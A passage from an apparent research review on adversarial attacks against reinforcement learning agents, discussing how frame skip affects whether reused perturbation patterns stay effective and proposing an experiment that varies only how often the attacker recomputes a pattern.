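Varying frame skip, the number of frames between an agent's decisions, would be a natural way to test the similarity explanation, because successive observations differ more when the skip is larger. Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues (2021) studied frame skip without attacks in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*. On many Atari games, agents learned much better policies when they repeated each action for several frames, in some cases as many as 180. The loss from repeating an action depends on a task property that the researchers call the "price of inertia".

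No attack study seems to have varied the frame skip, and the results would be hard to interpret if one did. A larger skip makes successive observations less alike, but it also makes each wrong action last longer and gives the attacker fewer chances to act. An experiment could avoid this problem by changing only how often the attacker computes a new pattern. Kos and Song did that in Pong and found that a pattern reused on the next nine frames worked as well as a fresh one. Repeating their test on robots and driving agents, with patterns from the previous frame, another episode and another task, would show how much the success of reused patterns depends on resemblance between frames and how much on the network.
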